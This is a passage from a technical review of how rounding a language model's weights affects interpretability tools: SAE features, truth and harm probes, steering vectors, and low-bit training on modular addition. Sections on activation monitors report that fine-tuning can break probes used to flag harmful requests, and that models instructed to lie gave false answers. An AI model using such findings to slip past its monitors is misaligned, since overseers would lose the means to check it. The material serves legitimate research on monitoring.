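Each model and its copies read the same Wikipedia text, about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. Every feature then had two lists of activations to compare, one from the original model and one from the copy. Duan's score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A feature "survived" if it scored above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5. Duan counted only features that fired on more than one token in a thousand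 in the original model, which left 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma.

| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
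| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Most features blur before they break. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features scored 0.9 or lower, but none scored below 0.5.

Steadily growing noise is enough to explain why survival falls steeply between 7 and 4 bits, without anything breaking at a particular precision, because it can push many features past the cutoff at about the same point. Suppose rounding leaves a feature's signal alone and adds independent noise. The correlation is then 1/√(1 + N), where N is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an N of about 0.23. If noise in the activations grows in proportion to errors in the weights, each bit removed multiplies N by four. Gemma's median feature had a correlation of 0.903 at 6 bits, so this predicts 0.72 at 5 bits and 0.46 at 4. Duan measured 0.78 and 0.45.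 The fit is worse at high precision, where the measured medians (0.95 at 7 bits and 0.97 at 8) are below the predicted 0.97 and 0.99.

### Can perplexity hide the damage?

Duan's main result is that rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.6% but degraded 18.7% of its features. Duan repeated the perplexity test with a sliding window, which gives the model more context. Perplexity was then 6.5% better than the original model's at 7 bits and 3.4% better at 6 bits, even though only about half of the 6-bit model's features had survived.

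The improvement is suspicious. The unrounded Gemma started with a perplexity of 458.5, almost seven times that of Pythia-70M, which has about a thirtieth of the parameters. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable, but the larger model would normally have the lower perplexity, and a gap this large suggests that something was wrong with the set-up. The sliding window brought Gemma's perplexity down to 46.4, which is still high. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports 410 for the same model, calls it "anomalously high", and gives the short context as a possible cause. A small change to the weights may well help a model that is already working badly. Gemma's feature scores came from the set-up that gave 458.5, so they should be treated with some caution too.

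The result is weaker in Pythia but easier to trust. Rounding the model to 7 bits raised its perplexity by only 2.3%, which many developers would accept, but degraded 13.7% of its features.

A model's outputs can stay mostly the same even when rounding changes its activations. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3-32B to the 4-bit NVFP4 format. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, although the final residual-stream vectors were off by about a quarter of their length. Each layer tended to add error that pointed against the error from earlier layers, which cancelled about half of the newly added error power over the first 48 of 64 layers. A randomly initialised copy of the model had almost no cancellation, and its final error was 5.5 times as large. The output layer then reduced the effect of the remaining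 error, especially on the tokens with the highest predicted probability. The top prediction still changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text, so benchmark averages are only a coarse measure of whether two models behave alike.

### Which features fail?

Duan could predict which features would survive at 6 bits using only the original model. The predictor was a logistic regression on four statistics: how rarely a feature fired, its mean activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to mean. Its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. Peak activation was the best single predictor. From the quarter of features with the lowest peaks to the quarter with the highest, survival rose from 13% to 96% in Pythia and from 5% to 92% in Gemma.

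This is probably because rounding disturbs strong and weak features by similar amounts, which is a larger proportion of a weak feature's activation. Gemma's SAE makes this worse because its activation function, JumpReLU, sets a feature to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). If the threshold is 5, a disturbance of −0.3 turns an activation of 5.2 into 0 but an activation of 40 into 39.7. The score may also favour features with high peaks, because a Pearson correlation depends mostly on the largest values. Such a feature can score well even if its weaker activations are scrambled.

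Rounding and pruning harm mostly the same features. Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Duan removed the smallest 17.5% of Pythia's weights and 16% of Gemma's, which raised perplexity by roughly as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 86% failed under both in Pythia and 79% in Gemma. If failures under the two methods were independent, the figures would have been about 24% and 37%. Gemma's 79% is close to the highest possible value because more features failed under pruning than under rounding. Nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. So a feature's vulnerability seems to depend mainly on how strong it is, and studies of pruning are at least indirect evidence about rounding.

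### Lost, rotated or only noisier?

A low score under a frozen SAE can mean that rounding rotated the feature's direction, added noise, or erased the feature. Suppose a feature scores 0.87 after rounding. The model might still represent it perfectly, but along a direction 30 degrees from the old one. The frozen SAE then picks up cos 30° ≈ 0.87 of the feature, mixed with whatever else varies along the old direction. If that other signal is unrelated to the feature and equally variable, the correlation is 0.87. The correlation would also be 0.87 if the direction hadn't moved but rounding had added noise with 0.58 times the feature's standard deviation. Training a new SAE on the rounded model could correct for the rotation but not the noise. Even a score near 0 is ambiguous, since a feature that had rotated by 90 degrees would look the same as one that had disappeared.

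Duan didn't train new SAEs or probes on the rounded models, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases. Other studies suggest that 4-bit rounding mostly adds noise, with some rotation, and that 2-bit rounding actually destroys features.

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) rounded Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ, a more careful method, and compared the 50 main directions of its activations with those of the original model. At 4 bits the overlap stayed above 0.8, where 1 means the same subspace, even on factual questions that the rounded model had started to get wrong. Most of the error lay outside those directions, as would be expected of random noise. At 2 bits both the overlap and the model's accuracy were close to zero.

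A test for rotation has to account for sampling noise, because researchers estimate directions from a limited number of prompts, and two estimates from the same model will also differ. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) examined one direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Within the 4-bit model, estimates from two halves of the prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The similarity between the 4-bit and full-precision directions was 0.965, which is too low for sampling noise to explain, so the direction had rotated slightly. Varshney detected no rotation at 8 bits.

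A small rotation hardly affects a linear probe. A second paper by Duan, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), found that probes trained on the original model lost a median of only 0.002 to 0.006 in AUC across several 8-bit and 4-bit methods. The information those probes use was still there, in nearly the same directions. These studies used different models and gentler rounding than the SAE experiment, so they don't settle what happened to its features, but they make it unlikely that most of the degraded features had disappeared.

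### How much do the percentages depend on the set-up?

The survival rates depend heavily on the cutoff Duan chose. At 6 bits, 62.4% of Pythia's features survived with a cutoff of 0.9. The figure would have been 80.1% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44.4% with a cutoff of 0.95.

The choice of layer matters even more. The main Pythia figures come from layer 4, where 62.4% of features survived at 6 bits and 38.0% at 5 bits. At layer 2 of the same rounded model, 99.95% and 94.7% survived. These differences suggest that the result depends on the layer, although Duan takes the layer 2 result as a sign that it isn't specific to one place in the network. More features may survive at layer 2 because errors have had fewer layers in which to build up. *RDQ* (2026) found that drift in the residual stream across layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the rise in Llama 3 8B's perplexity across the methods it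 tested. The two layers also have different SAEs, which could account for some of the gap.

Duan's rounding was also cruder than what most developers use. It gave each output channel of a weight matrix a single scale, so one outlier made the steps coarser for the whole channel. Developers usually have smaller groups of weights share a scale, and they often use a rounding method that uses sample text. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. AWQ finds the input channels with the largest activations and rescales them so that their weights lose less precision.

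Better rounding methods can make a large difference. *RDQ* reports that Llama 3 8B at 3 bits has a perplexity of 14.09 with round-to-nearest and 7.55 with the paper's own calibrated method. But no method is best in every case. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), GPTQ did the least harm overall, while AWQ reduced Gemma 3 27B's performance by about 20%. The same paper found that 4-bit round-to-nearest with groups of 128 weights clearly hurt Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues lost almost nothing on that model with round-to-nearest in the NVFP4 format, which uses smaller groups. Duan's SAE experiment included neither GPTQ nor AWQ, so its survival rates are probably too low for the 4-bit models people run.

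### Do old SAEs still work on a compressed model?

A more common test measures how well the original SAE reconstructs the compressed model's activations, and the results look much better than Duan's. A LessWrong post, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, applied Google's public SAEs to 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two Gemma 3 models. At 4 bits, the share of variance the SAE left unexplained rose only from 0.35% to 0.38% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.42% to 0.44% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Compression had moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's own error, which was enough to detect.

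Reconstruction can stay this good while features change. Suppose an activation is 10 units of feature A plus 0.5 of feature B, and after rounding it is 10 of A plus 0.5 of feature C. The SAE can reconstruct both vectors perfectly, but anyone relying on B would get the wrong answer. Missing a weak feature also barely affects reconstruction. If A and B are at right angles, an SAE that missed B would lose only 0.25% of the vector's squared length. The post notes that it didn't compare individual features.

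An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, which removes the weights whose size times typical input is smallest. Perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, yet the official SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. In *monosemanticity and quantization*, a blog post about a two-layer model, an SAE trained on a badly broken 4-bit version also reconstructed its activations well, although more than 80% of the SAE's features almost never fired. Even SAEs that have learned very little can score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with some parts fixed at random values explained only about 8% less variance than fully trained ones.

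The paper most likely to be cited on this question, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), tested pruning and left quantization to future work. Gupte et al. used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. For Gemma's residual stream, the SAE trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. They also tested whether changing one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, left its other attributes unchanged. The new SAE did better on cities and the old one did better on Nobel prize winners. Retraining therefore brought little benefit in the residual stream. The results for MLP outputs are harder to interpret because the pruned model's loss without any SAE, which should be the same in every comparison,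 was 5.06 in one and 3.13 in the rest.

Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on each pruned model and compared their features with those of the original model's SAE. Two features matched if each was the other's closest match and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After Wanda removed 30% of Gemma-2-2B's weights, 79% of features had a match in the new SAE. After magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs, only 21% did. SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared less than 4% of their features, so the 79% depended on using the same seed for both models. It measures how far pruning moves an SAE's solution from a common start, not what share of features the two models have in common.

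Their results give two more reasons not to treat survival as a measure of behaviour. In Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning (67% against 52%) but left the model with much worse perplexity (822 against 333). They also found that removing a feature with one of the best matches affected the output no more than removing one with one of the worst (the differences were at most 1.2%). They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance, which may be right, but the test seems too insensitive to show it. When removing a feature, they also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the SAEs they trained on unpruned models missed 36% to 41% of the variance. The change in output may mostly reflect that reconstruction error, which would be nearly the same whichever feature they removed.

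### Why do neuron counts look so stable?

Neurons seem to survive rounding better than SAE features do. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted dead neurons in 16-bit models and in their 8-bit and 4-bit copies. They called a neuron dead if its activation was zero on every input in the dataset, or stayed within 0.1 of zero for activation functions that rarely output exactly zero.

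| Dead neurons in the first layer | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 23.45% | 23.43% |
| Phi-2 | 21.51% | 21.52% | 21.46% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

Other neuron measures changed more, but in no consistent direction. The number of neurons with a large influence on predictions rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 at 4 bits and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The number of neuron pairs with nearly the same activity fell by 14% in Phi-2 and rose by 8% in Llama-2-7B. Singh and Sajjad ran these comparisons on a single question-answering dataset, so it's hard to know how much of the variation is due to chance.

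The dead-neuron count and Duan's correlations are compatible, because a neuron's activations can change completely without the neuron dying. A neuron counts as dead only if it never activates on the whole dataset, and moderate noise rarely causes that. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are (3, 0, 2, 0) in the original model and (0, 3, 0, 2) in the rounded copy. The neuron is alive in both, so the count is the same, but the correlation between the two sets of activations is −0.93. The count would also stay the same if 50 neurons died and 50 dead ones became active.

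Another difference is that Singh and Sajjad used standard 8-bit and 4-bit methods, which distort the model less than Duan's at the same number of bits. They also looked at neurons inside single MLP blocks, while an SAE feature is computed from the residual stream, where small errors from every earlier layer add up.

Checking whether the *same* neurons fire is more informative. Zhou and colleagues compared the 1% of neurons with the strongest activations in Llama 3.1 8B before and after rounding. The two sets still overlapped heavily at 4 bits, but at 2 bits the overlap was only about 0.1, and more than 30% of the inputs that switch neurons on or off had changed sign. Researchers could also calculate Duan's correlation for each neuron to see whether neurons blur as much as SAE features do.

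## Do probes and steering vectors still work on quantized models?

Rounding a model's weights degrades linear probes and steering vectors much less than SAE features. The losses are usually small at 8 and 4 bits, but there is very little evidence below 4 bits. Developers trained every model in this section in full precision and rounded its weights afterward, then briefly trained some of the 2-bit models again.

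Researchers can test a probe on a quantized model in two ways. They can refit it by training a new probe on the quantized model's activations, which shows whether the information is still linearly decodable, or transfer it by running the original model's probe unchanged, which shows whether the information is still in the same direction. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and quantization moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A new probe still separates them perfectly, but the original probe can't distinguish them because it uses only the first coordinate, which is now 0 for both. *ApexQuant* (2026) reports both tests for quantized image encoders.

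### Can a quantized model still tell true from false?

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested quantized versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 4-bit versions used AWQ and GPTQ. The 2-bit versions used AQLM, which stores groups of weights as entries from shared codebooks, and AQLM-PV, which adds further training.

The models had to label statements "True" or "False". The statements covered six topics: the locations of cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts. Some were plain, some contained "not", and others joined two claims with "and" or "or". The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on three of these forms.

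| | 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 2-bit AQLM-PV, one 16-bit codebook | 2-bit AQLM-PV, two 8-bit codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.2% | 95.1% | 96.8% | 85.1% | 68.5% |
| With "not" | 93.2% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 92.0% | 49.4% |
| With "and" | 95.0% | 90.4% | 94.9% | 91.3% | 81.1% |

One of the 2-bit models did no better than chance on statements with "not". (The paper's discussion swaps the two 2-bit versions; the figures here follow its results table.) Larger models lost less accuracy. At 2 bits, Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 98.0% to 97.2% on plain statements. Quantizing to 4 bits usually reduced accuracy little, although AWQ cut Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on "and" statements from 91.8% to 73.7%.

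For the probes, Fu and colleagues saved the residual stream at the last token before the answer and fitted a logistic regression at each layer. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, because a probe trained and tested on cities might learn about geography instead of truth, and averaged the accuracy over all six choices of test topic. Accuracy rose steeply from the lower to the middle layers and levelled off near 100% in the upper ones, in both the original Llama 3.1 8B and its 4-bit AWQ copy.

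The paper concludes that quantized models retain internal representations of truth, but its probing figures cover only the original model and the 4-bit AWQ copy, which answered about as well as the original. It has no probes for the 2-bit model that was guessing on "not" statements, where they would have been most informative. Zhou and colleagues found that a 2-bit Llama 3.1 8B had lost nearly all of its main activation directions, but they used GPTQ, which works less well than AQLM at 2 bits.

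Damage from quantization is also hard to see when probe accuracy is near 100%. A finer measure is the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each group. This ratio was highest in the original model, so quantization did reduce the separation between the groups.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but it can't show how the model uses it. When prompts told the models to lie, they often gave false answers, but the probes were as accurate as they were without that instruction. The models may still have used the information, since telling true from false is useful for lying. Full-precision models also gave false answers while the probes stayed accurate, so quantization didn't cause the mismatch.

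### Do old probes work without retraining?

Developers use some probes as monitors that flag things like harmful requests while a model runs. Retraining every monitor after each change to the model would be inconvenient, so Duan tested whether probes trained on the 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still worked on quantized versions without retraining. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts the model should refuse. Duan made 840 comparisons across several 8-bit and 4-bit methods, six layers and five training samples. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 16 of them (1.9%) and never fell below 0.70, Duan's cutoff for an unusable probe.

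Two other papers report similar results. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), quantizing Qwen2.5-7B changed the average AUC of frozen probes by less than 0.005. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to catch attempts to extract private information, reports that the probes work about equally well at 4, 8 and 16 bits.

Further training damaged the probes far more than rounding did. Duan fine-tuned the same models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. AUC then fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons, and to below 0.70 in about 14%. Refitting the probes typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. The worst results came from fine-tuning on top of a model in NF4, a 4-bit format whose levels suit bell-curve weights. Large drops occurred in 54% of those comparisons,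 even though NF4 alone did little harm.

This suggests that a probe fitted to the original model could fail after developers convert the model by quantization-aware training, as with Llama3-8B-1.58. The extra training could break the probe even if the rounding was harmless, though Duan didn't test any models of this kind. Models trained natively in low precision have no full-precision original to transfer a probe from, so researchers have to fit a new one.

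A probe's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual verdicts change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this by moving frozen probes between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and between batch sizes, with no low-bit weights involved. Changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. On identical prompts, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. But when a probe read text that the model was generating, and two runs had produced different words, 12.9% changed. Rounding to 4 bits also changes which words a model produces, so a monitor on generated text may give a different verdict just because it is reading different text.

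### How far do steering directions move?

Steering, like probing, can use either a new vector from the quantized model or the old one from the original.

Steering vectors extracted from a quantized model point in almost the same direction as those extracted from the original. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used harmful and harmless requests, much as Varshney did, to extract a refusal direction from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models. After quantization with AWQ or an 8-bit method, the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. After half the weights were pruned, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90. These figures exaggerate the difference between quantization and pruning, because the best layer and token position were selected separately for each model.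 The selection changed in four of the five pruned models, and the one where it stayed the same had the similarity of 0.90.

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) ran a broader test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They extracted vectors for sentiment and for the length of the model's reasoning, using the same example pairs at each precision. The vectors' similarity to their 16-bit versions was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4, with Llama 3.1 8B the most affected.

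Even at the lowest of those cosines, 0.945, an old vector still points mostly in the new direction, with an angle of 19 degrees between them. If the old vector has length 10, adding it moves the activations 9.45 units along the new direction and 3.3 units perpendicular to it. A slightly higher steering strength makes up for the shortfall, though the perpendicular part could have side effects.

Bhandari and Wade also tested whether steering harms a quantized model's other abilities more than it harms the 16-bit model's. At each precision, they found the steering strength that produced a matched change in sentiment, then measured how much accuracy fell on school mathematics problems. For example, if steering takes a 16-bit model from 90% to 86% and its quantized copy from 88% to 85%, the drops are 4 and 3 points, and the quantized drop minus the 16-bit drop is −1 point.

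| | Extra cost of steering, average of three models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | −1.0 points | −2.6 to +0.7 |
| NF4 | −1.7 points | −6.7 to +3.3 |

The 8-bit interval lies within the 3-point margin set in advance for treating two accuracy losses as equivalent. The NF4 interval doesn't, so steering could still reduce accuracy noticeably more in a 4-bit model than in a 16-bit one. Mistral 7B also makes the NF4 average look better than it should. Quantization alone had cut that model's accuracy from 54% to 35%, so steering had less accuracy left to reduce. In the other two models, steering reduced accuracy slightly more in NF4 than at 16 bits.

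Steering towards shorter reasoning barely worked at any precision. It cut the length by 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output became empty. Someone who tested only a 4-bit model might have blamed quantization for this.

### Can an old steering vector be reused?

Bhandari and Wade left this question for later work, and Makarov took it up in *One Vector or Many?* (2026). Makarov steered two models with about 2 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, away from toxic language. The simplest method added one vector, the average activation on non-toxic comments minus the average on toxic ones. A more elaborate method sorted activations into 32 clusters and shifted each token's activation mainly according to the nearest clusters.

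Makarov refitted the simple vector and several clustered maps on the quantized models. In NF4, the simple vector and the more stable clustered maps moved by 11% to 13% of their length, compared with 2% to 3% at 8 bits. For a clustered map, these percentages refer to its average push. A sideways move of 12% turns a vector by about 7 degrees.

Some movement is normal even without quantization. The NF4 shift was two to four times as large as the shift from refitting at full precision on a random 80% of the comments, but those samples overlap heavily with the full set. If one comment's activation has variance *v* and there are *N* comments, the mean of an 80% sample differs from the full mean with variance

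(1/0.8 − 1) × v/N = 0.25 v/N

The means of two entirely separate sets of *N* comments differ with variance 2v/N, which is eight times as much, or √8 ≈ 2.8 times the distance. By this measure, NF4 moved the vectors 0.7 to 1.5 times as far as collecting new comments would have, so 4-bit rounding changed them roughly as much as the choice of training data does.

The vectors and maps fitted at full precision also worked on the quantized models. At the highest strength Makarov tested, the 32-cluster map removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity at both 8 bits and NF4. In NF4, Makarov compared transferred with refitted versions and found no significant difference for the simple vector, the 32-cluster map or a third map. A fourth map often did worse when refitted, but it was unstable and changed a lot even when refitted at full precision.

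A non-significant difference could still be real, so the intervals matter more. Based on them, transfer could increase the toxicity remaining with the simple vector by at most 14%. On a scale from 0 to 1, that vector at the same strength cut Granite's average toxicity from 0.213 to 0.050, so transfer could add at most 0.007 for Granite and about half that for Gemma. This is good evidence that old vectors can work at 4 bits, but it comes from two small models and one behaviour, and Makarov refitted each map only once.

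### Why do SAE features do so much worse?

When Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B to 4 bits, only 12% of its SAE features survived. Probes hold up better, probably mainly because a typical probe uses one strong direction, while an SAE uses fixed thresholds to detect thousands of features, many of them weak.

Suppose rounding adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along every direction. A probe separates two equally common classes, whose scores average +2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An SAE feature switches on above a threshold of 1. In the table, the strong feature has a strength of 10 whenever it is present, and the weak one 1.2. For simplicity, both are zero on all other tokens.

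| | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a strong direction | AUC 0.998 | AUC 0.994 |
| Strong SAE feature | Strength 10 | Almost never switches off; correlation with original 0.999 |
| Weak SAE feature | Strength 1.2 | Switches off on 34% of its tokens; correlation about 0.79 |

The weak feature switches off whenever the noise is below −0.2, which happens 34% of the time. Its correlation is 0.79, so it would count as degraded in Duan's SAE experiment. The probe loses only 0.004 in AUC. Its scores before and after rounding have a correlation of 0.98, well above the 0.9 that an SAE feature needs to count as surviving, so the probe's good result isn't just due to AUC being a lenient measure.

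Probes on weak directions should be fragile too. If the two classes average +0.3 and −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the probe starts with the same AUC of 0.998, but the same noise cuts it to 0.79. Researchers seldom see such cases because they tend to choose to probe broad properties like harmfulness. Duan also excluded probes with an AUC below 0.75 on the original model, whereas the SAE experiment didn't screen out weak features.

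Steering vectors also benefit from averaging. If each comment's activation has an independent error of 0.5, the average over 2,000 comments has an error of only 0.5/√2,000 ≈ 0.01. Averaging doesn't shrink errors that are the same for every comment, but these cancel if they affect toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

Refitting is also more useful for probes than for SAEs. Researchers can compare a new probe's accuracy directly with the old one's, but a new SAE may differ from the old one just because it started from a different random seed.

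The probe and steering studies used gentler rounding methods than the SAE experiment, which may explain some of the contrast in results. None of these studies ran probes and a frozen SAE on the same rounded model, so they don't show how much of the contrast would remain if the rounding were identical.

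## Does low-bit training arrive at a different solution?

The models in the last two sections learned their features in full precision, and their weights were rounded afterward. A network trained with low-bit weights from the start has no earlier full-precision features to compare against, so researchers instead ask whether it solves a task the same way a full-precision network does. The clearest answer comes from a toy task, adding two numbers modulo 113 (taking the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37.

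### How a small transformer adds numbers

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer in full precision on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised those pairs but got most others wrong. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

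The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, so people call its method the clock algorithm. With 12 numbers instead of 113, neighbouring positions are 30 degrees apart, and 7 + 8 works like this:

1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 7 is at 210 degrees, or (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87).
2. The attention and MLP blocks multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The cosine is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. The sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. That point is at 90 degrees, the position of 3.
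3. The output layer scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

With 113 numbers, neighbours are about 3 degrees apart, and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, adding 1 moves *k*/113 of a full turn. In the main experiment, the network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50 if all five count equally.

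| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 barely distinguishes 45 from 37, because going from 37 to 45 rotates it by 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started. Frequencies 35 and 52 rule out 45 easily.

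Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Replacing the network's output scores with values computed from the formula alone cut the test loss by about four fifths. The cosine and sine of each summed angle were also linear directions in the MLP activations, so this network satisfies the linear assumption unusually well. Most of its neurons responded to a single frequency.

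### What changes with binary and ternary weights?

Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, trained networks of the same size with BitNet's binary or ternary layers in place of ordinary linear ones. Li kept the embeddings and output layer in full precision because he couldn't get the network to train with binary ones. A few frequencies again stood out in the embeddings and output scores, although Li had hoped that discrete weights would instead lead to a discrete algorithm that was easier to read.

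The output scores are better evidence than the embeddings because they depend on what the low-bit layers compute. A wave pattern in the full-precision embeddings shows only that those layers can make use of one. The output scores could also have looked very different. For example, the scores of a perfect lookup table, which gives the right answer 1 and every other answer 0, contain all 56 possible frequencies in equal amounts.

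Li doesn't show that these frequencies match those in the full-precision network, but they may not need to. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note that the full-precision networks Nanda's team studied used between three and eight frequencies. McCracken's team also proves that a small random selection of frequencies will usually separate the right answer from the wrong ones, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

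The low-bit networks were harder to interpret. A simple formula with one frequency explained most of what a typical neuron did in the full-precision network, clearly less in the binary network, and an amount in between in the ternary network. The rounding calculation for Gaussian weights predicts the same order, with about 36% of the power in a binary row lying outside the intended direction, compared with 21% for a ternary row. Although the formula fit the ternary network's neurons better than the binary network's, the ternary network had the higher test loss, about 0.03 compared with 0.01.

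The binary networks also tended to grok in far fewer epochs than the full-precision one and to overfit less at the start. Li suggests that restricted weights leave less room for memorising. That may be right, but the normalisation layer that Li had to add before the output, which Nanda's network didn't have, could also have changed the speed of learning.

None of the networks grokked without weight decay, which is odd in the binary case. In Nanda's account, the network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the clock circuit. Test accuracy jumps in the last phase, when weight decay removes the memorised answers. But if weight decay shrinks a binary layer's latent weight from 0.4 to 0.1, the network still computes with +1. Weight decay may have worked through the full-precision embeddings, or it may have made the binary weights easier to flip, and Li's experiment can't distinguish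 the two.

### Was it really the same algorithm?

Li cautions that the experiment covers one toy task and one basic method of low-bit training, and that it offers no conclusive evidence of which algorithm the networks learned. Other researchers had already found full-precision networks that solve the task with a different circuit, the "pizza", which averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them. On the 12-position circle, the average of 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68), which points at 225 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, or 90, which is again the position of 3. This method fails on that circle for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because they average to (0, 0). Both circuits put numbers on circles, so strong frequencies in the embeddings don't show which one a network uses.

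McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one general algorithm. In this algorithm, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the output layer picks the answer that best fits all the active groups. They found this structure in transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. If they are right, it matters less which version Li's networks learned.

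But it also makes Li's result less informative about language models. If nearly every architecture learns the same approach to modular addition, it isn't surprising that binary networks do too. A language model has many more ways to predict text about equally well, so precision might have more influence on which one it learns.

Li also gives a general reason to expect binary and full-precision networks to learn similar algorithms. A full-precision network can copy the weights of any binary network, and both learn by gradient descent, so a binary network is unlikely to learn something fundamentally different. But the fact that a full-precision network can represent the binary network's solution doesn't show that training would find it.

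### Do language models rebuild themselves below 3 bits?

The most-cited evidence on language models is Meta's *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which used quantization-aware training (QAT) to convert already trained full-precision models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters to low precision. It measured how far the weights moved by dividing the sum of their absolute changes by the sum of their original absolute values. For example, if the weights (1.0, −0.5, 0.5) become (0.8, −0.7, 0.9), the absolute changes add up to 0.8 and the original absolute values to 2.0, so the shift is 40%.

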